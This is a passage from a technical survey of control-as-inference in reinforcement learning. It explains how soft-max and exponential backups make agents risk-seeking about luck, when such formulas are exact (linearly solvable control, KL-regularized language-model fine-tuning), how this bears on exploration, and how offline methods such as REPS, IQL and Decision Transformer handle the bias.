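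The paper's second example shows that policy inference and the corrected backup can give different results. One action ends the run with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and brings the agent back to the same choice half the time. Policy inference compares "always take the reward" with "never take it". Their expected returns are 1 and 0, so the agent takes the reward with probability e/(1+e), or 0.73, regardless of how likely the second action is to bring it back. The entropy-regularized agent takes the reward with probability only 0.55.

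If this agent returns, it can choose again and earns another entropy bonus for doing so. Both effects make the unrewarded action more attractive. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for deviating from a uniform policy separates them, and raises the probability of taking the reward to 0.65. The two objectives are usually equivalent, but they differ here because the number of steps is random. The remaining difference from 0.73 comes from being able to choose again. With the entropy bonus, the optimistic backup gives 0.42 because it also overvalues the chance of returning.

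Policy inference cannot use the step-by-step calculation, because a policy's probability does not factor into separate probabilities for each state. A 4-by-4 grid with four actions in each cell has about 4.3 billion deterministic policies. The paper therefore approximates the distribution over policies with a method based on many simulated runs.

The results also depend on the scale of the rewards, as they do in the other exponential models. In blackjack, the approximate method had an average return of −0.19, compared with −0.06 for the best possible policy. Multiplying the rewards by 100 improved this to −0.12, as expected, because larger rewards concentrate the distribution on better policies. But smaller rewards worked better in Triangle Tireworld, a planning task in which a driver may get a flat tire with no spare. On one map, the driver reached the goal in 29% of runs with the original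 rewards and in 44% when the rewards were a fifth as large. An exact calculation would not behave this way, so the approximation probably got stuck on poor policies when the distribution was too concentrated. Soft actor-critic, the paper's comparison method, had similar trouble on this task at low temperatures.

### What the corrected objective still rewards

The corrected backup is neutral towards gambles over the value of the next state, but that value includes future entropy as well as future reward. If a state offers n actions of equal value v, its soft maximum is v + α log n. At α = 1, a state with ten actions that all earn nothing is worth 2.30, so the agent would prefer it to a state whose only action earns 2.

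*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* found a mild form of this in slippery grid worlds. Along the edges, soft actor-critic sometimes moved into the boundary, which adds randomness but doesn't help reach the goal. Policy inference largely avoided those moves, because a policy that always moves into the boundary from a given cell can leave that cell only by slipping.

Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from a uniform policy subtracts α log n from the value of a state with n actions. This removes the bonus for pointless options, but it undervalues the state when only one option is good. If one of ten actions gives a reward of 5 and the others give nothing, then at α = 1 the state's value is 5.06 with the entropy bonus and 2.76 with the KL penalty.

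The preference for options can also look like caution. An agent with two actions can choose between them at random on open ground, where both are harmless, but not on a ledge, where one is fatal. With the same reward otherwise available, the ledge is worth about 0.69 less at temperature α = 1, so the agent will avoid it even if nothing in the environment could push it off. This effect and the bonus for pointless options both shrink to zero as α approaches zero.

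### Robustness and its conditions

Random policies can also protect an agent against changes in the rewards or the dynamics. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves one result for each.

The result about rewards is easiest to see in a single decision. An adversary observes the policy π and replaces the reward r(a) with r̃(a). Suppose the average of exp((r − r̃)/α) over actions, weighted by the prior ρ, may not exceed 1. The KL identity from the first section then gives

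E_π[r − r̃] ≤ α KL(π‖ρ)

So the adversary can reduce the expected reward by at most α KL(π‖ρ), and it reaches this maximum by setting r̃(a) = r(a) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)). The worst-case expected reward is E_π[r] − α KL(π‖ρ), the same objective we derived from the evidence lower bound. Eysenbach and Levine use entropy instead of a KL penalty and extend the argument to multi-step problems.

In the running example, the best bound of 1.78 is therefore also a guarantee. Against the corrected policy, the worst adversary lowers the safe action's reward from 2 to 1.78 and raises the gamble's average from 1.5 to 1.78, so the agent averages 1.78 either way. If the agent always plays safe, the adversary can push its reward down almost to 1.31. This adversary is unusual in that it can lower some rewards only by raising others, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that lowers every reward.

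*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse, that for any set of possible reward functions, there is a reward function whose maximum-entropy policy performs best in the worst case over that set. The proof defines this reward as log π*(a|s), where π* is the robust policy, the one that performs best in the worst case. As the paper acknowledges, one must therefore solve the robust problem before knowing which reward to use.

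The result about dynamics has more conditions. Rewards must be positive and the transitions must have finite entropy. The agent must also train on a different reward from the one it is supposed to earn robustly:

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s'|s,a)

where T is the number of steps. Maximizing the entropy-regularized objective with r̄ then maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case value of the original objective. The logarithm makes the agent value large rewards less than proportionally. The second term rewards unpredictable transitions, which is the bonus that causal entropy removes. Eysenbach and Levine include it because an adversary has more difficulty exploiting transitions that are already random. It is constant when every state and action has the same amount of noise, but otherwise one needs to know the dynamics to compute it.

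The guarantee covers a larger set of disturbances when the policy is more random, so it needs a fairly high temperature. The set is hard to interpret because its measure of disturbance isn't zero when the dynamics stay the same. Eysenbach and Levine also point out that the set differs from the ones that robust control normally uses, so maximum-entropy policies may not be robust in those senses.

None of this makes the agent averse to risks with known odds. The corrected backup still assigns the gamble in the running example its average payoff, unlike the risk-averse backup described earlier.

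Experiments with maximum-entropy policies are encouraging for disturbances that varied behavior can avoid. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. A standard deterministic policy almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got around it. When they moved the puck partway through the task, only the policy trained at the highest temperature coped with larger shifts. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst position of the hole. Both kinds of policy handled small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy handled shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and both failed beyond that. On benchmark tasks with altered masses, maximum-entropy learning at a high temperature did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. All of these tests changed the task after training,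 so they don't show how the agents treated chance events that were already part of it.

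## Cases where the optimistic formula is correct

The repairs above all stop the agent from treating chance as something it can influence. In some problems the agent can influence it, and then the optimistic formula, α log E[exp(V(s')/α)], gives the exact value of acting well. The formula is also exact when a language model is fine-tuned on text that it writes itself. It is not exact when the agent is uncertain about a fixed fact that it can learn, but overestimating rewards in that case leads to useful exploration.

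### When the agent chooses the odds

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, describe a class of problems that Todorov introduced, in which the agent has no separate actions. If the agent does nothing, the system moves from s to s' with probability p(s'|s). These are the passive dynamics. The agent may replace them with other probabilities q(s'|s), at a cost proportional to KL(q‖p). Dvijotham and Todorov work in costs at a temperature of 1. In rewards and at a general temperature, the Bellman equation is

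V(s) = r(s) + max over q of { E_q[V(s')] − α KL(q‖p) }

and by the KL identity this equals

V(s) = r(s) + α log E_p[exp(V(s')/α)]

This has the same form as the optimistic backup, but here the next state actually comes from q and the agent incurs the control cost of the change. V(s) is therefore an ordinary expected return after control costs, with no preference for risk.

Suppose the agent in the running example could improve the gamble's odds by accepting this penalty. At α = 1, the gamble would be worth 3.81 after subtracting the penalty, so the agent would be right to prefer it to a safe 2. If the agent wrongly assumes it can improve the odds, it still chooses the gamble but receives only 1.5 on average.

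Best-case planning, the low-temperature limit, is also correct here. Dvijotham and Todorov use it to find shortest paths in a graph. Under their passive dynamics, the state moves to a random neighboring node. As the cost per step grows relative to the cost of control, the solution approaches the ordinary shortest path.

The appeal of these problems is computational. If z(s) = exp(V(s)/α), the Bellman equation becomes linear:

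z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) × E_p[z(s')]

In a standard test, a car has to drive down one hill and park on another. Dvijotham and Todorov report that solving the linear equation for this test gave controls as good as those from two classical algorithms, ten times faster than policy iteration and a hundred times faster than value iteration. Solutions to problems that differ only in their final rewards can also be combined, since any weighted sum of their z functions solves another problem of the same kind.

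These conveniences don't show that the formula suits a given problem. Bhole and colleagues prove that the optimistic policy also has them, even though its agent controls only its own actions and acts as if it controlled everything else too.

The formula is exact only if the controller can bring about anything that could happen by chance, and nothing else, and the control cost is the KL divergence. Dvijotham and Todorov leave out discounted problems because the Bellman equations for these problems aren't linear, but the log-average is still exact if γV(s') replaces V(s'), where γ is the discount factor.

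Dvijotham and Todorov add risk attitude to these problems separately, using a second player like Whittle's who either helps or hinders the controller. In their example, a driver tries to stay as high as possible on a landscape with two hills. One is tall and so steep that a small push sends the car down, and the other is lower and gentler. The driver favors the steep hill with a helper and the gentle hill with an adversary. Without a second player, the driver spends about the same amount of time on each.

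### Noise and control through the same channel

Hilbert Kappen independently developed a continuous-time version, path-integral control. The state x changes according to

dx = a(x) dt + B(x) (u dt + σ dω)

where a(x) is the drift, u is the control and dω is random noise. The matrix B(x) determines which directions the control and the noise can push in, and it is the same for both. Over a short time h, the control moves the average next state by hB(x)u, while the noise has variance hσ²B(x)B(x)ᵀ. The KL divergence between the controlled and passive distributions is then h|u|²/(2σ²).

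A penalty of α per unit of KL divergence is therefore a control cost of α|u|²/(2σ²) per unit of time. If the real cost is ½R|u|², the two agree only when

α = Rσ²

so nobody is free to choose the temperature. In discrete time the agent could also change the shape of the noise, which a real control u cannot do, but Dvijotham and Todorov note that this extra freedom makes no difference as the time step shrinks to zero.

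The linear example from earlier shows how this differs from the optimistic error. There the agent acted once, before the noise arrived, and optimism at α = 1 made it remove only a third of each deviation instead of half. Now let the agent steer continuously for one unit of time, with the same total noise, the same final cost of ½x'² and a control cost of ½u² per unit of time. Since R and σ² are both 1, α must be 1, and the formula gives

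V(x) = log E[exp(−½(x + w)²)] = −¼x² − ½ log 2

where w is the total noise. This is exactly the best expected value that any controller can achieve, and the tilted distribution moves the expected final state to x/2, as it should. The formula has already accounted for the agent's control. The optimistic agent in the earlier example chose an action and then applied the soft maximum to the noise as well, so it relied on help that never came.

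The result fails if the temperature is wrong. At α = 0.1, the formula uses a tenth of the true control cost. The agent then removes 91% of the deviation instead of half, and the part of the cost that depends on x is 67% higher than necessary. The result also fails for noise that the control cannot counteract, such as a gust that pushes a vehicle in a direction its motors cannot. For such noise, an ordinary average is correct.

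### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers often fine-tune a language model by having it write responses, scoring them, and training it towards higher scores. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x,y), the objective is

maximize E_π[r(x,y)] − α KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL identity gives the solution and its value:

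π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

V(x) = α log Z(x) = α log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/α)]

The average is over the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and α = 0.2. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the probability to 94%. V(x) is 0.55, the new average reward of 0.94 minus a KL penalty of 0.39.

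The same calculation works one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let V(c) be the log-average over the reference model's continuations of a partial text c. Then

π*(token | c) = π_ref(token | c) exp((V(c + token) − V(c))/α)

If a first token raises the reference model's chance of a correct answer from 10% to 50%, it raises V from 0.55 to 0.86. The fine-tuned model is 4.7 times as likely as the reference model to write that token. One can also use weights like this 4.7 to guide the reference model as it writes, without training it.

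This has the form of the optimistic backup, which treats continuations that the reference model seldom produces as achievable. They are achievable here because fine-tuning can make the model more likely to produce them. The state is the text so far, and appending a token to it has only one possible result. All the randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, which training can change, so the optimistic and corrected backups agree.

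The formula is also exact for diffusion models, which generate an output such as an image by removing noise in steps, as long as the score of the finished output isn't random.

### Text that the model does not write

Many language models now search the web, run code and hold long conversations. A search result or a user's reply becomes part of the text, but the model doesn't generate it. Graders' scores can also be random, especially when the graders are people or other language models.

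Let o stand for everything random that the model doesn't control, with probability p(o|y) after the model writes y. The objective contains the reward only through its average over o, so the correct solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(E[r(y,o)]/α)

Applying the closed form to whole transcripts gives instead

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) E[exp(r(y,o)/α)]

Suppose a model can answer from memory, which always scores 0.6, or rely on a search that finds the right page 40% of the time. The search scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The reference model does each half the time, and α = 0.2:

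| Model | Probability of searching | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exponential of the average reward | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Average of the exponential reward | 0.75 | 0.45 |

With the wrong formula, fine-tuning makes the model worse. Lowering α to 0.1, which should make the model optimize the score more closely, raises its probability of searching to 96%.

A noisy grader has a similar effect. If a response's scores are normally distributed with variance v, the wrong formula multiplies the response's weight by exp(v/(2α²)). Noise of the same size on every response cancels out, but with uneven noise the formula favors responses with more variable scores. Suppose one response always scores 0.8 and another averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the reference model writes both equally often and α = 0.1, the correct solution picks the second response 18% of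 the time and the wrong one picks it 62% of the time.

In a longer exchange, the correct calculation of V depends on whether the model or an outside source writes next. Before a token the model writes, V is the log-average over the reference model's choices, and before outside text, it is an ordinary average over what may arrive. The two-temperature equation of Rosas and colleagues can express this if the inverse temperature for outside text is zero. In Levine's terms, exact inference is right for the model's own tokens, and variational inference is needed for outside text.

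Randomness that the model sees before it writes causes no error. Prompts are random, for example, but each has its own V(x), and the overall value is the ordinary average of these. An error would arise only from averaging exp(V(x)/α) across prompts, which would treat the model as if it could choose easy prompts.

Training the model directly to raise its average reward minus the KL penalty also optimizes the right objective, since it never exponentiates a reward. The problem can arise when an algorithm uses the closed form as a shortcut, particularly if it estimates that form from sampled runs.

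### Ignorance and luck

Probabilities can also describe what an agent doesn't know. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses a biased coin to distinguish this uncertainty from randomness. Someone who keeps flipping the coin becomes more certain of the probability of heads, but the next flip stays just as random. The uncertainty that data can reduce is called epistemic, and the randomness that remains is called aleatoric.

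To see why this matters for optimism, change the running gamble so that its payoff is fixed. It always pays 5 with probability 0.3 and always pays 0 otherwise, and the agent finds out which by trying it once. Its average payoff is still 1.5 and its optimistic value at α = 1 is still 3.81. The table gives the average total reward over several rounds:

| Rounds | Always safe | Gamble every round (luck) | Try once, then pick the better action (fixed fact) |
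|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 288.6 |

When the payoff is fixed but unknown, trying the gamble is worthwhile as soon as there is a second round. One try also ends the optimism, because the agent then knows whether the action is worth 5 or 0. If the payoff is instead drawn at random each time, the agent already knows the odds and has nothing to learn, so the premium of 2.31 never shrinks. Every gamble then loses 0.5 on average compared with playing safe.

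### K-learning

O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, applies exponential utility only to what the agent doesn't know. If the agent's belief about the mean reward of an action is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, its certainty equivalent is exactly m + v/(2α). More observations make v smaller. O'Donoghue assumes that it falls at least as fast as σ²/(n+1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The values are then

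K(s,a) = E[mean reward] + c/(2α(n+1)) + (sum over s' of E[p(s'|s,a)] V(s'))

V(s) = α log (sum over a of exp(K(s,a)/α))

The constant c is σ² plus the square of the number of steps left, where the second term covers uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(K(s,a)/α).

K-learning takes an ordinary average over next states, so it is the corrected backup plus a bonus for ignorance. When the odds are known, it gives the running gamble its correct value of 1.5.

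Its guarantee bounds regret, the total shortfall from what the best policy would have earned on average. With S states, A actions, episodes of L steps and T total steps, O'Donoghue proves that the expected regret grows no faster than L^(3/2) √(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per step therefore approaches zero as T grows. No algorithm can do better than √(LSAT) on every problem, so the bound is within a factor of L of the best possible.

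The proof first shows that V(s) is never below the expected value of acting optimally, where the expectation is over the agent's beliefs. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the gap between V and what the agent earns. The proof then shows that this gap is the sum of the bonuses along the way, plus α times the entropy of the actions. The bonuses shrink as the agent visits states, and O'Donoghue lowers α roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. A premium for luck would break this second step, because it doesn't shrink with visits.

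The formula is therefore right in a weaker sense than in the control and fine-tuning problems, where it equals the reward the agent earns. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, and another either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability. An agent that knew the second action's reward would earn 1.5 on average, but the soft maximum is at least 1.77 at every temperature. O'Donoghue also gives a version of K-learning that searches for the temperature with the lowest bound.

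The guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the agent's prior beliefs, so it doesn't protect an agent whose prior is badly wrong. It also assumes that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each episode starts afresh. It doesn't justify exploring when one bad try does lasting damage or when there won't be another round in which to use what was learned.

### What the corrected backup lacks

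The repairs that remove optimism about luck don't make an agent optimistic about the unknown. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) show how much this matters in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* by adding more actions to the problem just described. The known action still gives a reward of 1 and the unknown one gives either 2 or −2, but all the others give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries the unknown action immediately.

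Soft Q-learning, which uses the corrected backup, gives the unknown action its average value of 0. K-learning applies exponential utility to the uncertainty. With ten actions, ignoring the slight difference between the known ones, they try the unknown action first with these probabilities:

| Temperature α | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 75% |

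If both possibilities are equally likely, the lowest achievable regret is 1.5, because the first try adds 3 to the regret half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues report a regret of 2 for Thompson sampling, which picks each policy with the probability that it is the best, and at most 2.2 for K-learning. The regret of soft Q-learning grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

Long sequences make the problem worse. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) consider a chain of L states whose last state gives a fixed but unknown reward of either 1 or −1. Each move along the chain gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. Because the average reward at the end is zero, soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at each state, and the expected number of episodes before it reaches the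 end grows at least as fast as 2^L. Thompson sampling takes two episodes on average, while the paper's proposed method, VAPOR, takes one. VAPOR approximates the probability that the best policy would visit each state and take each action, and it adjusts its optimism and randomness separately for each state-action pair.

O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSea, a grid where only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with grid size, while K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well on large grids. Versions with small neural networks gave similar results. These problems are built to require exploration, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that methods like soft Q-learning can do extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck.

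They trace the failure to the optimality variables. In control as inference, an action's probability of being "optimal" depends on its estimated reward but not on how sure the agent is of that estimate. The resulting posterior generally has little to do with the probability that the action is actually the best.

### Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart

Later work also rewards epistemic risk. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same bonus, variance divided by twice the temperature, to train policies. But exploration bonuses can easily reward luck too. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some exploration methods fail to separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

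*Tractable Optimism*, by Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, proposes using the optimistic model itself for exploration. The agent has an estimate of the dynamics but may plan with more favorable dynamics, subject to a KL penalty. The paper argues that this amounts to maximizing the average return plus its variance divided by 2α, where the variance reflects the agent's beliefs about an unknown parameter of the dynamics.

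These are two different objectives. If the agent knows that the running gamble wins 30% of the time, its beliefs have no variance, so the bonus is zero and the gamble is worth 1.5. But an agent that may tilt the estimated transitions still values the gamble at 3.81 at α = 1, and keeps gambling when it has nothing left to learn. The tilt disappears only if the penalty grows as data accumulate. Bhole and colleagues do not settle how to schedule the penalty or whether the regret guarantee for optimistic exploration still holds in their version.

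*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) shows that even uncertainty about a learnable quantity isn't always a reason to explore. In the problem it studies, each option has a hidden average reward that drifts over time, and the agent observes only noisy payoffs. More drift and more noise both make the agent less certain. Piray proves that more drift never lowers the value of exploring, because there is more to learn, while more noise never raises it, because each observation reveals less. K-learning doesn't follow this rule, since its bonus increases with σ, which is larger when rewards are noisier.

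Piray also derives exploration rules from control as inference. With the usual exponential optimality variables, the rule adds a bonus of the variance of the hidden reward divided by 1 − γ. It has no direct way of telling drift from noise. Replacing the exponential with an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 leads to a rule called CAUSE, which does distinguish them. The table gives the regret on simulated problems with four options, where lower is better. UCB, a standard method, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate:

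| Rule | Drift and noise both vary | Only noise varies | Only drift varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never explore | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Exponential optimality | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
| UCB, two standard deviations | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| UCB, one standard deviation | 41.4 | 82.2 | 104.7 |
| CAUSE | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The exponential rule does much worse than never exploring. Piray blames its fixed planning horizon and its inability to separate drift from noise, but UCB can't separate them either and does far better. The size of the bonus is probably the larger problem. With γ = 0.95, as in these tests, a variance of 25 gives a bonus of 500 under the exponential rule and 10 under UCB with two standard deviations. Piray didn't tune the exponential rule's temperature, whereas K-learning's guarantee depends on a schedule for the temperature. The comparison between CAUSE and UCB is better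 evidence that separating drift from noise matters. Tuned UCB statistically tied with CAUSE in two of the three settings, but did worse when only the noise varied.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, use separate parts of a neural network to estimate reward and the agent's ignorance. One part learns average values. Another learns to cancel a fixed random function at the states and actions the agent has tried, and the remaining error measures how unfamiliar a state and action are. A third part carries this measure back from later states, so the agent can head for unfamiliar states many steps away. The policy that gathers data maximizes the average value plus a multiple of this long-range measure.

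Random rewards don't enter the measure of unfamiliarity, so it can shrink with experience even where outcomes stay random. This also means the measure doesn't reflect Piray's point that noisier rewards make exploring less useful. The method, DEVOTE, reached more new states and earned more reward than strong alternatives on a range of simulated control tasks. Two of the test environments, a cart that swings up a pole and a U-shaped maze, have deterministic physics, so results there can't show how well the method avoids chasing lucky outcomes.

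## How luck returns through sampled experience

The corrected backup averages over next states before it takes any exponential. An agent that knows the dynamics can compute this average directly, but a learning agent usually has only a record of single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Each transition includes whatever luck the agent had. An algorithm that applies an exponential, a maximum or a filter for success to each transition separately, and averages only afterwards, becomes risk-seeking even if its designers started from the corrected backup.

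### What different losses estimate

Suppose an agent has tried the running gamble many times and wants one number, Q, for its value. Learning algorithms usually choose the Q that minimizes a loss, which measures how badly Q fits the observed payoffs. The squared error is smallest when Q equals the mean payoff. An expectile loss is a squared error that gives payoffs above Q a weight of τ and payoffs below it a weight of 1 − τ. The table compares these with two other rules:

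| Rule for choosing Q | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.50 |
| Expectile loss, τ = 0.7 | 2.50 |
| Gumbel loss (defined below), α = 1 | 3.81 |
| Expectile loss, τ = 0.9 | 3.97 |
| Largest payoff observed | 5.00 |

Every rule gives the safe action its constant payoff of 2, so only the squared error ranks the two actions correctly. More data makes each estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards 1.5.

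More computation can make the risk-seeking worse. Suppose a planner simulates each action one or more times and picks the action with the best single run. It gambles 30% of the time with one simulation per action and 97% of the time with ten. This differs from overestimation in Q-learning, where taking the maximum over actions favors those whose values are overestimated. Those errors can shrink as the agent learns, but learning doesn't reduce the spread of the gamble's payoffs.

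### Relative entropy policy search

Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2010, improves a policy in rounds. Each round maximizes the average reward while keeping the new distribution of states and actions within a KL divergence of ε from the old one, q. In *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, van Hoof, Neumann and Peters (2017) derive the solution:

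p(s,a) ∝ q(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/η)

δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s)

Here η acts as a temperature. The algorithm finds η and V by minimizing

g(η,V) = ηε + η log E_q[exp(δ(s,a)/η)]

These formulas treat luck correctly because δ already contains the average over next states. The original algorithm doesn't have that average, so it uses the value of the one next state it observed, which moves the averaging outside the exponential. The error enters twice, first when the algorithm fits V and again when it uses exp(δ/η) to weight the actions that the new policy should copy. In the running example, with both actions equally common in the data and η = 1, the correct weights give a 0.38 probability of gambling. The sampled weights give 0.86, as if the agent had conditioned on success.

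*Logistic Q-Learning* (Bas-Serrano, Curi and colleagues, 2020) attributes the bias to "the conditional expectation appearing in the exponent". One remedy is to estimate that expectation before exponentiating. Van Hoof and colleagues do this with a regression that averages V over the states that followed similar state-action pairs. If the regression treats no two samples as similar, their method reduces to the original one.

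Bas-Serrano and colleagues instead add a Q-function, so that the agent can compute its policy without knowing the dynamics. Their loss still has an average over next states inside an exponential, so replacing that average with single samples still biases it. They bound this bias in terms of the algorithm's regularization parameters. The variance formula from the first section suggests why such a bound is possible, since luck raises the value by roughly the variance divided by twice the temperature. To minimize the loss, they set up a game between a learner, which adjusts Q, and a sampler, which shifts weight between recorded transitions according to their errors. The KL identity explains why the sampler can favor lucky transitions but is penalized for doing so.

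The squared error has a similar weakness if an algorithm adjusts the prediction and the target together. The variance of the next state's value then becomes part of the loss, so the algorithm can reduce the loss by making values too similar across states. Holding the target fixed while fitting Q avoids this.

### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning uses previously collected data. The agent can't try anything new, so nothing corrects it if it overvalues an action missing from the data. Several methods therefore look for the best value among the recorded actions only.

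Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, estimate a soft maximum over recorded actions by minimizing

L(V) = E[exp((Q − V)/α) − (Q − V)/α − 1]

The derivative of the loss with respect to V is zero when E[exp((Q − V)/α)] = 1, which gives V = α log E[exp(Q/α)]. An algorithm can therefore find the soft maximum by gradient descent, without listing every action. Garg and colleagues derive this loss by assuming that errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. The loss resembles the LINEX loss from econometrics and is close to a squared error at high temperatures.

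The formula is right for actions, since the agent chooses them. Fitting Q with the same loss, using r + V(s') as the target, would give the optimistic backup. Garg and colleagues warn of this "over-optimism about dynamics", and their main algorithm fits V with the Gumbel loss and Q with the squared error. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) describes the same division. One of Garg and colleagues' variants has no separate V and fits Q with the Gumbel loss, which is correct only when the dynamics are deterministic.

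The exponential isn't essential to the problem. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use expectiles to estimate the value of good actions. They first consider fitting Q with an expectile loss directly to observed rewards plus next-state values. They reject this because a high target may come from a "lucky" transition instead of a good action. Their method again separates the two steps:

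V(s) = upper expectile of Q(s,a) over recorded actions

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

The squared error in the second line produces the average. In the running example with τ = 0.7, fitting everything with one expectile loss values the gamble at 2.5. The two-step method values it at 1.5 and, if both actions are equally common, values the starting state at 1.85. As τ approaches 1, the two-step estimate for the starting state approaches the value of the best recorded action, while the single-loss estimate approaches the value of the best recorded outcome.

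Both papers report strong results on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. In one of the kitchen tasks, Extreme Q-Learning scored 73.8 and implicit Q-learning 46.3. But because most D4RL tasks are deterministic or nearly so, these scores provide little evidence about the benefit of averaging over luck first. The argument for the separate fit is mainly mathematical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches implicit Q-learning with separate fits for V and Q.

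### Copying the actions in good runs

Reward-weighted regression doesn't need a value function. The agent runs its current policy, gives each run a weight, and trains a new policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to those weights. The weight is often exp(R/α), where R is the observed return.

Suppose an agent chooses at random between the two actions in the running example and records 100 typical runs: 50 safe ones, 15 winning gambles and 35 losing ones. At α = 1, the 15 winning gambles carry 85% of the total weight, so the new policy gambles 86% of the time. This policy is a sample estimate of the M-projection from the second section.

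Two small changes to the weights would remove the preference for luck. Weighting each run by the exponential of its action's average return lowers the probability of gambling to 0.38. Weighting each run by its return rather than its exponential, as in Toussaint and Storkey's linear model, lowers the probability to 0.43. Kostrikov and colleagues use weighted regression to obtain their final policy, but their weights come from the learned Q-function, which has already averaged over next states.

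In longer runs, luck after an action creates a bias because some actions lead to more variable results than others. Luck before the agent reaches a state adds only noise, because on average it changes the weights of all the agent's actions there in the same way.

Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in many small steps, show the same connection. Granados and Pacheco show that the gradient of exponential utility for a whole run weights the run's actions by the exponential of its return. A small step of reward-weighted regression from the current policy therefore raises exponential utility, even if no one intended it to. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) compares such gradients on a simple linear system and finds that the risk-seeking gradient can point away from the optimum when it gives more weight to uncertainty than to expected return.

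### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer (2021) treats offline reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the next action from earlier states and actions and the return from the rest of the run. Once the model is trained, a user specifies a high return and takes the actions the model predicts.

Acting on the prediction can lead to a bad choice even when the prediction is perfectly accurate. In the running example, with both actions equally common in the data, asking for a return of 5 makes the agent gamble every time and earn 1.5 on average. Asking for 0 produces the same behavior, because only the gamble ever pays 5 or 0. Asking for 2 makes the agent play safe. Copying the best 10% of recorded runs, another common baseline, also produces an agent that always gambles.

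Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate the failure in a task with three actions. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The data come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble that averages −2.5. A model trained on these data and asked for a return of 1 therefore earns

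(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could earn a sure 1. More data would not change this result.

Paster and colleagues also work out which requests such a model can reliably fulfill. Let I(τ) be the feature of a run that the user asks for, such as its return, and let z be the requested value. They call z "consistently achievable" if the policy trained to produce it always does so. Assuming unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, they prove that a value z found in the data is consistently achievable if and only if

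p(s_t | earlier states and actions, I(τ) = z) = p(s_t | earlier states and actions)

at every step. In other words, learning that the run will meet the request must not change the odds of any transition. When this holds, the trained policy and the real dynamics together reproduce the distribution of the successful runs, all of which have I(τ) = z. A return of 5 in the running example fails the condition, because it raises the probability of winning the gamble from 0.3 to 1. The theorem thus rules out requests that would tilt the dynamics.

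Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over runs that behaved similarly. It has three phases:

1. A neural network assigns each run to a group. It has to make the group informative about the agent's actions, but a second network tries to predict the next state from the group label and the history. Training penalizes the first network when the label helps with that prediction, which discourages it from sorting runs by luck.
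2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average return.

In the running example, an ideal grouping would put all gambles together, whether they won or lost, and give them an average return of 1.5. Asking for a return of 2 would then lead to the safe action, and nobody could ask for 5 because no group averages that much.

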